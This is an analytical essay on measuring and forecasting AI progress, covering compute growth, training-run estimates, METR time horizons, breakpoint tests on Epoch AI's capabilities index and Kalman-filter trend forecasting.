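As with the dates of models, this delay affects the long-run growth rate only if it changes. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Suppose the stock of chips sold triples in a year and the delay falls from two quarters to one. The operating stock then gains five quarters of growth in four quarters, so it grows 3.9-fold. If the delay instead rises from one quarter to two, the operating stock grows only 2.3-fold, although chip production is the same in both cases.

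### Measuring one company's capacity in gigawatts

Power capacity is another measure of installed computing power, and the one OpenAI has disclosed. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so capacity roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, roughly a quadrupling each year. Computing power grew faster than power capacity because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

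OpenAI's figures are rounded to one decimal place, which makes the early growth rate uncertain. The 0.2 GW figure could be between 0.15 and 0.25, and the 0.6 GW figure between 0.55 and 0.65. Growth in 2024 was therefore between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold. The range for 2025 is narrower, from 2.8-fold to 3.5-fold.

Some companies' gigawatt figures also count only the power for computing equipment, while others include cooling and other losses, which can raise the total by 10% to 70%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns a 90% probability that OpenAI's figures count only computing equipment. If a company changed its definition between two reports, the change would appear as growth or decline.

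Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power from its electrical power capacity, then checked the result against a second method based on spending on cloud computing, which requires estimating a year-end rate from yearly totals. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, giving 1.74 million H100e from power and 1.64 million from spending. They differ more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000. These figures imply that OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second. Epoch AI prefers the first because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power capacity directly. The uncertainty intervals overlap, but the growth rate remains uncertain even though the methods agree closely on the latest level.

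### The largest machines

Data on individual supercomputers show how much computing power a developer could use in one place. Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Their main growth rates are for the leading systems, not the average system or the worldwide total. Each year, the leading systems' performance grew by a factor of 2.5, their hardware cost by a factor of 1.9 and their power needs by a factor of 2.0. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and needed about 300 MW of power. If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 GW.

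More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Five years of growth at that rate would produce nearly four times as much capacity as growth at 2.5-fold a year. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year.

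The faster growth in computing capacity may reflect a real change of pace, but the two studies also cover different facilities and periods. One follows leading supercomputers over several years, while the other follows record data centres over about two. Growth measured from a short series of records is also sensitive to the starting point. Epoch AI lists a Google data centre with 80,000 H100 equivalents on 11 August 2024 and Colossus with 100,000 on 2 September. By 23 June 2025, the record was 300,000. These figures give a doubling time of 166 days when measured from the first record and 185 days from the second, although the two records are only 22 days apart.

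Incomplete coverage can also affect the record. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 44% of global AI computing power, at 86 sites. The size of the largest known data centre is therefore a lower bound on the actual maximum, although the biggest sites are hard to miss in the satellite images and permits that Epoch AI uses. If a later search finds an early site larger than the known record, the starting level rises and the measured growth rate falls.

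### Faster growth without any owner speeding up

A total can speed up even when each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose one owner has a stock of 10 units that doubles every year, and another has a stock of 1 unit that grows fivefold:

| Year | First owner | Second owner | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 2.3-fold |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 65 | 2.6-fold |
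| 3 | 80 | 125 | 205 | 3.2-fold |

The total's growth factor each year is the average of the two owners' growth factors, weighted by their shares at the start of that year. The faster-growing owner's share rises from 9% to 20% to 38%, which pulls the average up. Because of this composition effect, a statistical test might correctly find that the total has accelerated, but it would be wrong to infer that either owner had changed its behaviour.

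This effect could soon matter for worldwide computing power, because OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry as a whole. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two companies have 20% of the world's stock and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. But the total can only keep tripling if everyone else slows down, from 2.75-fold growth in the first year to 1.3-fold in the fifth. If everyone else kept growing at 2.75-fold, growth in the total would rise from 3.0-fold to 3.4-fold over the same period (calculated from Epoch AI's figures). Today's growth rates are compatible with either outcome, so a forecast needs an assumption about whether chip factories can expand fast enough to support the faster growth.

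A large total can also hide rapid growth in one of its parts. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) estimated the US stock of computing power from official figures on investment and depreciation, and assumed that AI used a constant fraction of it. They compared progress in AI with computing resources that double roughly every two years. They point out that the constant fraction is a problem because Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If that ratio is a reasonable guide to AI's share, these figures imply that computing power for AI grew about 16% a year faster than the total.

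### Compute per training run

Estimates of growth in training compute have varied far more than those for chips. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) covered a larger set of milestone models over a much longer period. According to Douglas and Verstyuk, it found a doubling time of six months after 2010 and a slower trend for a separate group of very large models. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold.

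| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone models | 1952–2010 | 18 months | 1.6-fold |
| OpenAI | Largest training runs | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone models | 2010–2022 | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models | Late 2015–2022 | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
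| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

The difference between OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and the later estimate of six months need not mean that growth slowed. Sevilla and colleagues found that the large-scale models started out using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the existing trend, and this jump occurred during the period OpenAI studied. Five years of growth at a six-month doubling time gives ten doublings, and the jump adds another 6.6 to 10. A line from the first year to the last would then have a calculated doubling time of 3.0 to 3.6 months, so a single jump on top of the slower trend is enough to produce OpenAI's figure. Anyone who expected the jump to repeat would have forecast far too much compute. Over five years, growth at OpenAI's rate produces more than 60 times as much compute as growth at Epoch AI's.

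The jump also explains why the large-scale group could have the slower trend. Its first models already used far more compute than others of their time, so the increase from them to later members was smaller. Epoch AI's current estimate covers language models since 2020 and excludes the game-playing systems that stood out in the earlier data. As with capability scores, the rule for selecting frontier models can change the slope.

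Training runs have also grown faster than the machines available for them. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the performance of leading supercomputers grows 2.5-fold, other factors must account for the remaining doubling each year. Some of the gap may arise because the two growth rates cover different periods. Developers can also train for longer, use more of each machine's peak speed, switch to number formats with fewer bits or connect several sites. Most of these methods have limits. For example, a developer can extend a training run from one month to two and then to four, but doubling it every year would soon delay each model by years.

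### What is known about recent training runs

Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that it had only limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the fivefold growth rate mainly describes the years up to 2025.

In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and had applied it to a smaller model. GPT-5 therefore set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index without setting one for training compute. Frontier series for capability and compute can contain different models, so an analyst can't assume that a new capability record needed a larger training run.

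Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since taken first place on the capabilities index, but outsiders can't check the prediction without a figure for its training compute.

Post-training also makes training compute harder to define. It can involve generating large amounts of text with one model to train another, and analysts may disagree on whether to count the compute used to generate it. If they count it for new models but not for old ones, they will overstate growth. The total for one training run also leaves out the compute used for other research. In March 2026, Epoch AI reported that final training runs account for a minority of what AI companies spend on compute for research and development. A company can therefore expand its research quickly while its largest training run stays the same size.

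### How missing values distort the end of a trend

Missing estimates distort a trend most when they fall at the end of a series, and the effect depends on how the analyst handles them. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year for six years, but there are no estimates for the sixth.

If the analyst fits a line only to the first five years, the slope is correct for those years but does not cover the sixth. A daily running maximum carries the last known record forward, so the series stays flat for a year. The fitted growth rate then falls to 4.4-fold over all six years and to 2.2-fold over the last two, which looks like a sharp slowdown (arithmetic).

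Missing values are also unlikely to be random. Developers of the most capable models have commercial reasons to keep training compute secret, while developers of open models often publish model and training data sizes, which outsiders can use to estimate compute. The newest known values may therefore come from smaller training runs. Suppose frontier compute grows 5-fold a year and an analyst has one value for each year from year 0 to year 6. The first six are correct, but the last comes from an open model trained with a tenth of the compute of the leading model. The fitted growth rate is then 3.9-fold a year.

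It is safer to end the fit at the last date with good coverage and put bounds on the period after it. For the year from July 2025 to July 2026, Grok 4 provides the lower bound, and OpenAI's computing capacity provides a rough upper bound for its own training runs. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format that developers have commonly used for training. Running all of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e for 90 days at 40% of that speed would produce about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4. If OpenAI continued to quadruple its capacity each year, the upper bound would have doubled to about 10²⁸ by the middle of 2026.

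At fivefold growth, the largest training run in July 2026 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a quarter of that limit. The trend could therefore have continued, but the bounds allow anything from no growth to about 20-fold growth over the year, so they can't show whether it did.

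## Choosing the fitting window and testing for a change of pace

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for the 50% time horizon: 196.5 days for models released since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. These imply that the horizon grows 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold or 17-fold a year, depending on the window.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
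|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

METR gave no interval for the shortest window, where one matters most. The 196.5-day figure also mixes two editions, because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running them on the new tasks. The new tasks cut the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, so a line from the first pair to the second became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two columns measure slightly different things.

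In September 2026, the text of METR's tracker page did not include an updated doubling time. Poleg, whose chart site *Old/New* uses METR's results file, reports doubling times of about 188 days for the full record and 129 days since 2023, with data up to April 2026. Both are close to the January figures.

### Start dates chosen after seeing the data

Every model released after 2023 belongs to all three windows, so the full-record figure already includes the fast recent growth. The pace before 2024 must therefore have been slower than one doubling every 196.5 days. But an analyst who picks the start date after looking at the chart will tend to exaggerate the change of pace.

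Even if the pace never changes, random errors in the scores make some windows look faster than others. The expected overestimate from choosing the fastest window follows the same formula as that from choosing the best of several noisy scores. Suppose an analyst compares five separate windows with the same true growth rate, and each estimate of that rate has a standard error of 15%. The fastest estimate will be about 17% too high on average, and the expected gap between the fastest and the slowest is 35%.

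Short windows are the most likely to produce extreme values. For evenly spaced releases,

standard error of the slope ≈ σ × √12 / (√λ × L^1.5)

where σ is the typical distance between a score and the line, λ is the number of releases a year and L is the length of the window in years. A two-year window has 5.2 times the standard error of a six-year window.

The start date can also change the measured rate by including or excluding a single jump. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier rose by 16.5 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Starting with o1 in December 2024 lowers the rate to 13.4 because the window then excludes the gains from o1-mini and o1 (arithmetic).

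Analysts can guard against this by choosing the start date for a reason unrelated to the scores, or by plotting the growth rate for every possible start date. The best check is to wait for new data. When METR introduced its measure in March 2025, METR suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* points out that this estimate was based on only six models.

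Later models have confirmed the faster pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 346 days later, has one of about 12 hours, which works out to a doubling about every 97 days. Nobody could have chosen the 2024 start date to fit these results, so they are much better evidence of a faster pace than the original six models.

### How much the latest models weigh

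The fewer models a window contains, the more its slope depends on the last one. If a window contains n evenly spaced models and the last one is too high by some amount, the share of this error that passes into the fitted growth over the whole window is

6(n − 1) / (n(n + 1))

The first and last models' share is 45% with 11 models and 90% with four. A trend fitted to four models therefore depends almost entirely on the first and last.

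METR measured four record models from 2025 on both sets of tasks: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Fitting a line to these four, with and without the last, gives the following doubling times (arithmetic):

| Models in the fit | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 124 days | 120 days |
| Without Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 days | 95 days |

Including Claude Opus 4.5 makes growth look faster on the original tasks but slower on the newer ones, because GPT-5's horizon had risen so much there. Someone writing in autumn 2025 would have reported a doubling every 135 days or every 95 days, depending only on the task set.

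Published estimates also varied. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer record. He concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. Five months later, METR's estimate from newer tasks was 88.6 days for 2024 and 2025 combined.

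### Epoch AI's search for a breakpoint

Instead of choosing a start date by eye, an analyst can let the data choose the date at which the pace changed. Epoch AI did this for its capabilities index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It calculated the running maximum, which left 17 record models, and fitted a line with one bend:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before it and b + c after it, and the two parts of the line always meet.

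Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of the breakpoint date τ, spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates. For each one, it fitted a, b and c together by least squares. It kept the date with the smallest sum of squared distances between the scores and the line. An earlier version fitted the two parts separately and moved the second to meet the first. Epoch AI changed the method after readers objected, and the change moved the breakpoint by one day.

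The best-fitting date for a change of pace was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year until then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. A similar search on METR's time horizons found a speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra flexibility. Epoch AI used two standard criteria, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

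AIC = n × ln(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln n

In both, n is the number of records, S is the sum of squared distances and k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower values are better. The straight line has two parameters. The line with a bend has four, because Epoch AI counted the breakpoint as a parameter.

| Line | Sum of squared distances | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
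| One bend | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The sums of squared distances come from refitting both lines to Epoch AI's table, and the other figures are Epoch AI's. Adding the bend reduces the sum by 42%, enough that the bent line scores better on both AIC and BIC. Epoch AI converts the differences in score into an evidence ratio of 13.5 on AIC and a Bayes factor of 5.7 on BIC, both in favour of the bend.

Epoch AI measured the uncertainty by resampling the full dataset and rebuilding the frontier each time. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the breakpoint. The data therefore show more clearly that the pace changed than when it changed. The breakpoint interval starts three days after the release of GPT-4 and ends about three weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so it is too wide to link the change to any one event.

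### What AIC and BIC leave out

AIC and BIC add a fixed penalty for each parameter, but counting a breakpoint's date as one parameter may penalise it too little. If the pace never changed, there is no true breakpoint to estimate, and the search picks, from thousands of dates, the one where random errors look most like a bend. This can improve the fit by more than an ordinary parameter would. If the search counted as three parameters, the bend would still have the better AIC, by 1.2, but the straight line would have the better BIC, by more than two.

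Simulation gives a more direct answer. The analyst generates many artificial data sets from a straight line plus random errors, runs the entire search on each, and counts how often the bend improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real data. The statistician Harold Hotelling's geometric formula gives an upper limit on this probability without simulation. For 17 evenly spaced records with independent, normally distributed errors, the limit is about 4%. If Epoch AI had fixed the date of the bend in advance, the probability would have been 0.7% (own calculations).

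Searching for the date of the change therefore weakens the evidence by a factor of up to six, though a real change is still the more likely explanation. A lower AIC is weak evidence by itself. By the same formula, a model with a bend would have the lower AIC in up to a third of records with no change of pace, and the lower BIC in up to a sixth.

Epoch AI also resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, and the fit with a bend scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. This shows that the result does not depend on one or two models. Resampling does not correct for the search for a bend, because each sample comes from records that already contain the apparent bend. Real errors are also not independent. Neighbouring records can fall on the same side of the line, which creates apparent bends more often than independent errors would.

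### A bend in April or a jump in September

Epoch AI compared the bend only with a straight line, but the same records also fit another description. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, which belongs to the first generation of reasoning models. If the frontier jumped at that point and then followed a new line, the fit looks like this:

| Description | Points a year before | Jump | Points a year after | Sum of squared distances | AIC |
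|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend on 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | – | 15.5 | 138 | 43.6 |
| Jump and new slope on 12 September 2024 | 8.3 | 4.7 points | 13.5 | 133 | 45.0 |

I calculated the second row from Epoch AI's table, counting five parameters. The jump fits slightly better than the bend but uses one more parameter, so the bend has a slightly better AIC. The difference is too small to choose between them.

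Under both descriptions, the frontier now advances faster than it did before 2024. The bend gives a larger increase in slope because it has to spread the jump over the following months, which accounts for about a quarter of the apparent increase. A bend in April suggests that something sped up progress before reasoning models reached the public, while a jump in September points to the reasoning models themselves.

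Later data have not shown whether the bend or the jump is the better description. If the two lines continue to 9 June 2026, the bend predicts a score of 162.9 and the jump predicts 161.1. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5, and its 90% interval includes both predictions.

The April date is partly due to the apparently misdated entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro in Epoch AI's table. Without that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets the record in June instead, and the best date for the bend moves to mid-May. The AIC values become 43.9 for the bend and 44.3 for the jump, which is practically a tie (own calculation).

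The first records affect the estimated speed-up even more. Epoch AI added the four models from before 2023 to lengthen the series, although their scores are very uncertain, and says that leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions. Without them, the speed-up remains, but the fit starts with GPT-4, whose record lasted almost a year, and the slope before the bend drops from 8.3 to 1.3 points a year. The slope after the bend is then 16.0 points a year, much the same as with the four models included, so the speed-up factor becomes 12 instead of 1.85 (own calculation).

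### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 with more measures and more curves. It used its capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. For each, it compared eight descriptions of progress:

- a single straight line
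- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
- a straight line or a line with one bend, whichever BIC prefers
- a line whose slope increases with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

On METR's measure, the exponential describes growth that is faster than exponential, because the data are already logarithms.

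Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted scores not used to fit them. In expanding-window validation, the analyst fits each curve to the early part of the record and measures its errors on later models, then adds one observation to the fitting window and repeats this until the record ends. For the capabilities index, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI calculated errors over several periods but chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors in the six months after each window.

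Testing how well a curve predicts the next models is stricter than using AIC or BIC. A flexible curve that follows random errors will usually predict those models badly, so the test penalises overfitting without needing an explicit penalty for each parameter.

On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This is similar to the jump and new slope described above, except that which line applies depends on the type of model rather than on a date found by searching. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

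WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI says this may be because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained their models for. But the data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change.

The comparison has two limitations. Epoch AI chose its list of curves in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived. An analyst in June 2024 would be very unlikely to have proposed a separate line for them, so the winning description relies partly on hindsight, even though the validation hides the later scores. Epoch AI also allowed the five smooth curves to speed up but not slow down, so the test can distinguish steady from accelerating progress but was not designed to detect a smooth slowdown.

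### Do METR's data favour one curve?

A curve can fit past data well without determining the future trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on LessWrong, analyses the individual task results behind Time Horizon 1.1 instead of one horizon per model. It estimates task difficulty and model ability together, and models ability over time as one of four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-shaped curve that levels off. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

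All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts soon diverge. The table gives the average predicted dates on which the 50% horizon reaches one month, and later 125 years, of human work.

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The S-shaped curve almost never reaches either length, because it levels off first. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The post also includes a fit of a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data contained no information about that date.

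Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the other curves would probably fit the earlier models badly. He expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period. The author then added the earlier models and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well. None fitted closely, because the data have a visible kink that a single smooth curve cannot reproduce.

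METR leaves out S-shaped curves for its own reason, which is that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. METR also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. These points justify not forecasting a particular ceiling, but they don't show that no ceiling exists. The recent doubling time of about four months is largely undisputed in this exchange. The data can't show whether it will stay constant, and the answer changes the forecast for the longest tasks by years.

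### Few long tasks, and fewer timed ones

The time horizons of the newest models depend on the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, people have completed only five under timed conditions, so METR relies on estimates for the rest. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, wrote in the discussion of the LessWrong post that he was surprised this limitation did not get more attention. He recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

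Adding more long tasks has made the time horizon estimates for the newest models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the original tasks to 2.3 times with Time Horizon 1.1, which has about twice as many long tasks. METR's November 2026 update adds far longer tasks.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but allowing for people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

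The doubling time is more stable because an error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. Errors that grow with task length still do. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who finish faster than a typical professional would. This can't be tested with the public data.

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or one doubling every 151 days. If METR's recorded times are correct for short tasks, but a typical professional would take twice as long as recorded on tasks near the upper end, the growth includes one more doubling, which works out to one every 131 days. METR's data would then understate the pace.

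### Whether the scale itself bends

A change of pace can also come from the scale used to measure progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that a task becomes harder for AI systems by the same amount each time the time humans need for it doubles. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they estimated the relationship between human time and AI difficulty without that assumption. Their method predicted held-out results better than METR's.

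Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly increases between about two and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between about two and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability can produce several doublings of the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they question what a doubling means.

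GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and the best model reached 30 minutes around October 2024. If the flat stretch exaggerated growth, it did so only during those 19 months, and measured growth should then have slowed. Instead, the horizon kept doubling about every 97 days between February 2025 and February 2026. The flat stretch may make growth in the window since 2024 look faster than it was, because the window's first models fall inside the stretch, but it cannot explain the growth that followed.

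The capabilities index supports this reading, because it does not use human times and also shows a speed-up in 2024. But another distortion could affect both measures, because both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks, and developers have used it heavily since 2024. Agreement between the measures is good evidence that AI models improved faster on this kind of task, but much weaker evidence that they did so on work that is hard to check. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own result.

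Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, makes the more basic objection that a higher benchmark score may show that one model is better than another without showing by how much. If scores only rank models, they can't show whether progress is speeding up. For example, scores of 10, 20 and 40 in successive years seem to accelerate, but their logarithms rise by equal steps, and a ranking gives no reason to prefer either scale.

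This objection is strongest against gradual acceleration, because a sudden change is harder to remove by changing the scale. A smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a bend by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. It also preserves jumps. If progress changed abruptly in 2024, the change would therefore appear on every smooth scale. However, there are too few records to measure the slope just before and just after a date. Analysts have to use data from a year or more on each side, and over such periods the choice of scale matters again. The scale itself may also bend, as METR's seems to at two minutes and 30 minutes.

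Measurements from everyday work could help to settle what the benchmark trends mean. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its own research tasks to measure the length of task that AI completes with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that real work is messier. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's November update, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models to be useful. This result describes ability at one time, so it can't show how fast ability is growing. Naam's comparison does measure growth, but only over four months at one company.

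### Annualising a few months

Growth over a few months can look spectacular when an analyst converts it to an annual rate. If a quantity changes by a factor of r in d days,

annual factor = r^(365/d)

The exponent magnifies any error in r as well as the growth itself.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists their horizons as about 5.9 and 12 hours. The horizon roughly doubled in 56 days, which is equivalent to about 100-fold growth a year. METR first reported 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and corrected it in March. The original figure is only 21% higher than the corrected one, but using it with the same starting value would raise the annual growth factor to about 350.

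## Forecasting from irregular series whose growth changes

The three doubling times that METR published in January 2026 lead to very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Extrapolating from its release to 31 December 2026 gives a horizon of 22 hours using the doubling time for models since 2019, 45 hours using that for models since 2023, and 124 hours using that for models since 2024 (our calculation).

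*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who now works at METR, handled this ambiguity. In January, she calculated that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated at about 12 hours. By March, she considered her forecast much too conservative.

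### Letting old data fade

The simplest forecast extends a straight line fitted to a chosen window. Every model inside the window counts equally and every earlier model counts for nothing. A rolling fit keeps the length of the window fixed and moves it forward as time passes. A weighted fit uses all the models but gives older ones less influence. It minimises

Σ w_i (y_i − a − b·t_i)², with w_i = 2^(−age_i / H)

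where H is the half-life, the age difference that halves a model's weight.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI later scored it at 167 on its capabilities index. As a test, the table shows the score each method would have predicted for the release date from the record models in Epoch AI's table of 1 September (own calculations).

| Fit | Records used | Points a year | Forecast for 3 September |
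|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line since September 2024 | 13 | 14.2 | 165.3 |
| Weights with a half-life of 180 days | 13 | 14.9 | 165.9 |
| Rolling window of 12 months | 7 | 18.3 | 167.5 |

The rolling fit came closest, but its slope has a standard error of 1.3 points a year, twice that of the longer fit. Its first point, GPT-5 Pro, is also about two points below the longer fit, which makes the rolling fit steeper. A shorter window or half-life responds sooner to a real change in growth, but a lucky score also affects it more.

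### A trend whose slope can drift

A more flexible model assumes that the growth rate itself changes gradually. Because AI models arrive at irregular dates, it is easiest to write this model in continuous time. The level L is the capability of the frontier, and the slope S is its current growth rate:

dL = S·dt + σ_L·dW₁

dS = σ_S·dW₂

y = L + e

Here W₁ and W₂ are independent random walks in continuous time, which drift by an amount with variance Δ over any gap of Δ years. The constants σ_L and σ_S set how strongly the level and the slope drift, and e is the measurement error in a score, with variance R. Over a gap of Δ years, these equations become

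new level = L + S·Δ + a random change with variance σ_L²·Δ + σ_S²·Δ³/3

new slope = S + a random change with variance σ_S²·Δ

The Δ³ term appears because a change of slope early in the gap keeps adding to the level until the gap ends. If σ_L and σ_S are both zero, the model is an ordinary straight line. If σ_S is large, old scores have little effect on the estimate of the current slope, much as in a fit with a short half-life.

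The uncertainty of a forecast depends on how well the analyst knows the present level and slope. If these estimates have variances P_L and P_S and a covariance of C, then

variance of the forecast level = P_L + 2ΔC + Δ²P_S + σ_L²Δ + σ_S²Δ³/3

The first three terms carry today's uncertainty forward, and the last two allow for changes that have not happened yet. For illustration, suppose that P_L = 1, C = 1, P_S = 4 and both drift constants are 2, with scores in index points and time in years. The 90% interval around the forecast level then widens as follows:

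| Time since the last score | Fixed line | Drifting level and slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | ± 2.2 points | ± 2.7 points |
| 6 months | ± 2.8 | ± 3.7 |
| 1 year | ± 4.4 | ± 5.8 |
| 2 years | ± 7.5 | ± 10.4 |
| 4 years | ± 14.1 | ± 21.7 |

The choice between the two models hardly matters over a few months, but over four years the drifting model's interval is about 50% wider, mostly because of the Δ³ term.

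### One step of the Kalman filter

The usual way to estimate such a model is the Kalman filter, a procedure that works through the scores in date order. It extends the current estimate to the date of the next score, compares the forecast with the score, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it. The gain, which is the share of the distance it moves, is

gain = variance of the forecast level / (variance of the forecast level + R)

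Suppose that on 9 June 2026 the estimated level is 162.0 and the slope is 14.2 points a year, with the same variances as above. GPT-6 Astra arrives 86 days (0.236 years) later. The forecast for that day is 162.0 + 0.236 × 14.2 = 165.35, with a variance of 2.65. A measurement error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points gives R = 2.25, so the gain is 2.65/(2.65 + 2.25) = 0.54.

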